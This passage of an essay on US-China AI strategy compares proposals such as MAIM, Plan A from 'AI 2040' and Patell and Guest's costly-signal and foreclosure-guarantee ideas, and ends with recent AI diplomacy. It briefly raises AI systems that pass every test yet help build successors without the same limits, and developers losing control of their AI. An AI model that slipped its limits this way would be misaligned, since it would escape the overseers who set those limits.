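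*AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, describes Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario that removes the leader's advantage before making both sides vulnerable. Governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. They also deliberately create "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each can destroy the others' computing power. Plan A is closer to the ABM Treaty than MAIM is in one way, because governments would agree to be vulnerable. But it would require a much larger sacrifice than the treaty did, since Nixon and Brezhnev gave up defences that worked badly and the leading AI companies would have to give up their lead.

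### Promising not to use an advantage

A leader might also calm its rivals by convincing them that it will not use its power against them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, published the same month as Mazarr's essay, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could credibly promise not to "trample" other countries, meaning to threaten their survival, even if AI made that easy.

Patell and Guest say such a promise is meant to protect the United States from a preventive war, though some readers may see it as a gift to America's enemies. They point out that American governments sometimes designed their nuclear forces for stability when they could have pushed harder for the ability to win a war with the Soviet Union.

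One way to make a promise believable is to attach a cost to it, which students of international relations call a costly signal. The details of the cost matter a great deal, as a simplified version of Patell and Guest's model shows. Suppose an aggressive leader would gain V from trampling a rival, and a restrained leader would gain nothing. If the United States breaks its promise, it loses m. An aggressive leader will keep the promise only if

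m ≥ V.

If the gain is 100, the penalty has to be at least 100. A president could create such a penalty by making a public commitment, since breaking it would damage their reputation. This is known as tying one's hands. But if AI raises the gain to 1,000, a penalty that would once have restrained any president becomes easy to accept.

Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, which is Powell's argument about commitments applied to the promises themselves. Damage to a state's reputation is an especially weak penalty here because other countries normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, and a state that dominated them might no longer need their cooperation. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary either.

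Spending money in advance works even less well. If the United States pays m whatever it does later, an aggressive leader compares V − m with −m. The difference is still V, so the payment does not change the decision. It also does not reveal the leader's intentions, because an aggressive leader would pay any amount that a restrained one would. If the rival would otherwise start a war in which the United States would lose 30, a restrained leader would pay up to 30 to avoid it. An aggressive leader who also expected to gain 100 would pay up to 130.

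Patell and Guest therefore prefer costs that the United States could recover by keeping its word. It could place some of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if it broke its promise. This part of their proposal most resembles MAIM because it deliberately leaves valuable computing power exposed, but the penalty would follow an act of aggression rather than the building of an AI system. They see several problems, including that a country powerful enough to overpower its rivals might also be able to take its chips back by force.

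A president's promise may also be sincere but not last, because voters may replace him or power may change him. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. In an earlier example from their model, a rival would attack if it thought the chance of American aggression was above 30 percent. If each new president had a 10 percent chance of being aggressive, the chance that at least one of the next three would be aggressive is about 27 percent. For the next four it is about 34 percent, so the promise would no longer be enough to prevent an attack. The promise may not have to last that long, though, if the rival expects to catch up sooner.

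The other approach is to make aggression impossible, or at least very difficult, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. They describe several forms it might take:

- AI systems that lack the abilities needed to trample another country, or reliably refuse to help with it
- weapons that can fire only in response to an attack
- missiles that disable themselves on entering a particular country's airspace.

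A working guarantee would remove the need to trust future presidents. But nobody knows how to make AI systems refuse harmful requests reliably. A system that passed every test could still make scientific discoveries that others turned into weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits. Rivals would also need proof that the United States had no secret AI systems, which is again the problem of observability. A weapon that responds only to an attack has to recognise one. Its owner might try to fool it into firing when there was no attack, and an enemy might try to fool it into doing nothing during one.

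They also consider automatic penalties, such as a switch that cuts power to military datacenters if the United States launches a first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a milder version, called snapback, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025. Russia and China said the result had no legal force, so even a penalty designed to be automatic depended on other governments to enforce it.

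Patell and Guest also suggest more ordinary measures. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike, or reduce the secrecy around weapons developed with AI. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their AI systems should behave. No single measure would reassure a rival that was certain of American aggression, but Patell and Guest think a combination might be enough for one that was merely worried, because the measures would only have to make war look like the worse choice.

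The end of the ABM Treaty gives some support to their doubts about promises. The United States withdrew lawfully, under a different president from the one who had signed the treaty, and after the balance of power had moved heavily in its favour. It was not preparing to trample Russia. But a Chinese official could reasonably ask why an American promise about superintelligence would last longer.

### Where the proposals and the governments stand

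The proposals differ in what they protect and in what they ask a rival to believe.

| Proposal | What it protects | What it exposes | What a rival must believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Each state's ability to stop a bid for dominance | AI projects | Sabotage would work, and projects within the agreed limits are safe |
| Plan A in *AI 2040* | An agreed delay and a balance between many developers | Every party's computing power and research | Cheating would cost it its chips, and nobody else is cheating |
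| Resilient Equilibrium | AI projects and essential services | Some information about intentions and plans | The other side will not attack, and no sudden leap to supremacy is coming |
| AGI Rideout | AI companies and the military's ability to answer new weapons | Very little | An attack would gain little, and new weapons would not bring victory |
| Restraint, as Patell and Guest describe it | Rivals' survival, and the United States from preventive attack | American freedom of action, and possibly AI systems and chips | The United States will keep its promise after it becomes much stronger |

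AGI Rideout requires the least trust, and the United States could begin it alone. But it does the least to address the danger that a developer loses control of its AI, because a well-protected project is harder for outsiders to stop. MAIM and Plan A do more to address that danger, but they require rivals to accept being vulnerable to attack.

The American and Chinese governments are at a much earlier stage. Their officials held a first meeting on the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump and Xi held a summit in May 2026, Xi visited Washington in September with AI on the agenda, and the White House took steps towards a hotline for AI incidents.

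Each of the proposals could use a hotline, but a hotline would not commit either side to leaving the other's projects alone. Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and took another nine years to reach the ABM Treaty. China has no comparable history of inspections with the United States. It did not join the ABM or Open Skies treaties, and in July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan.
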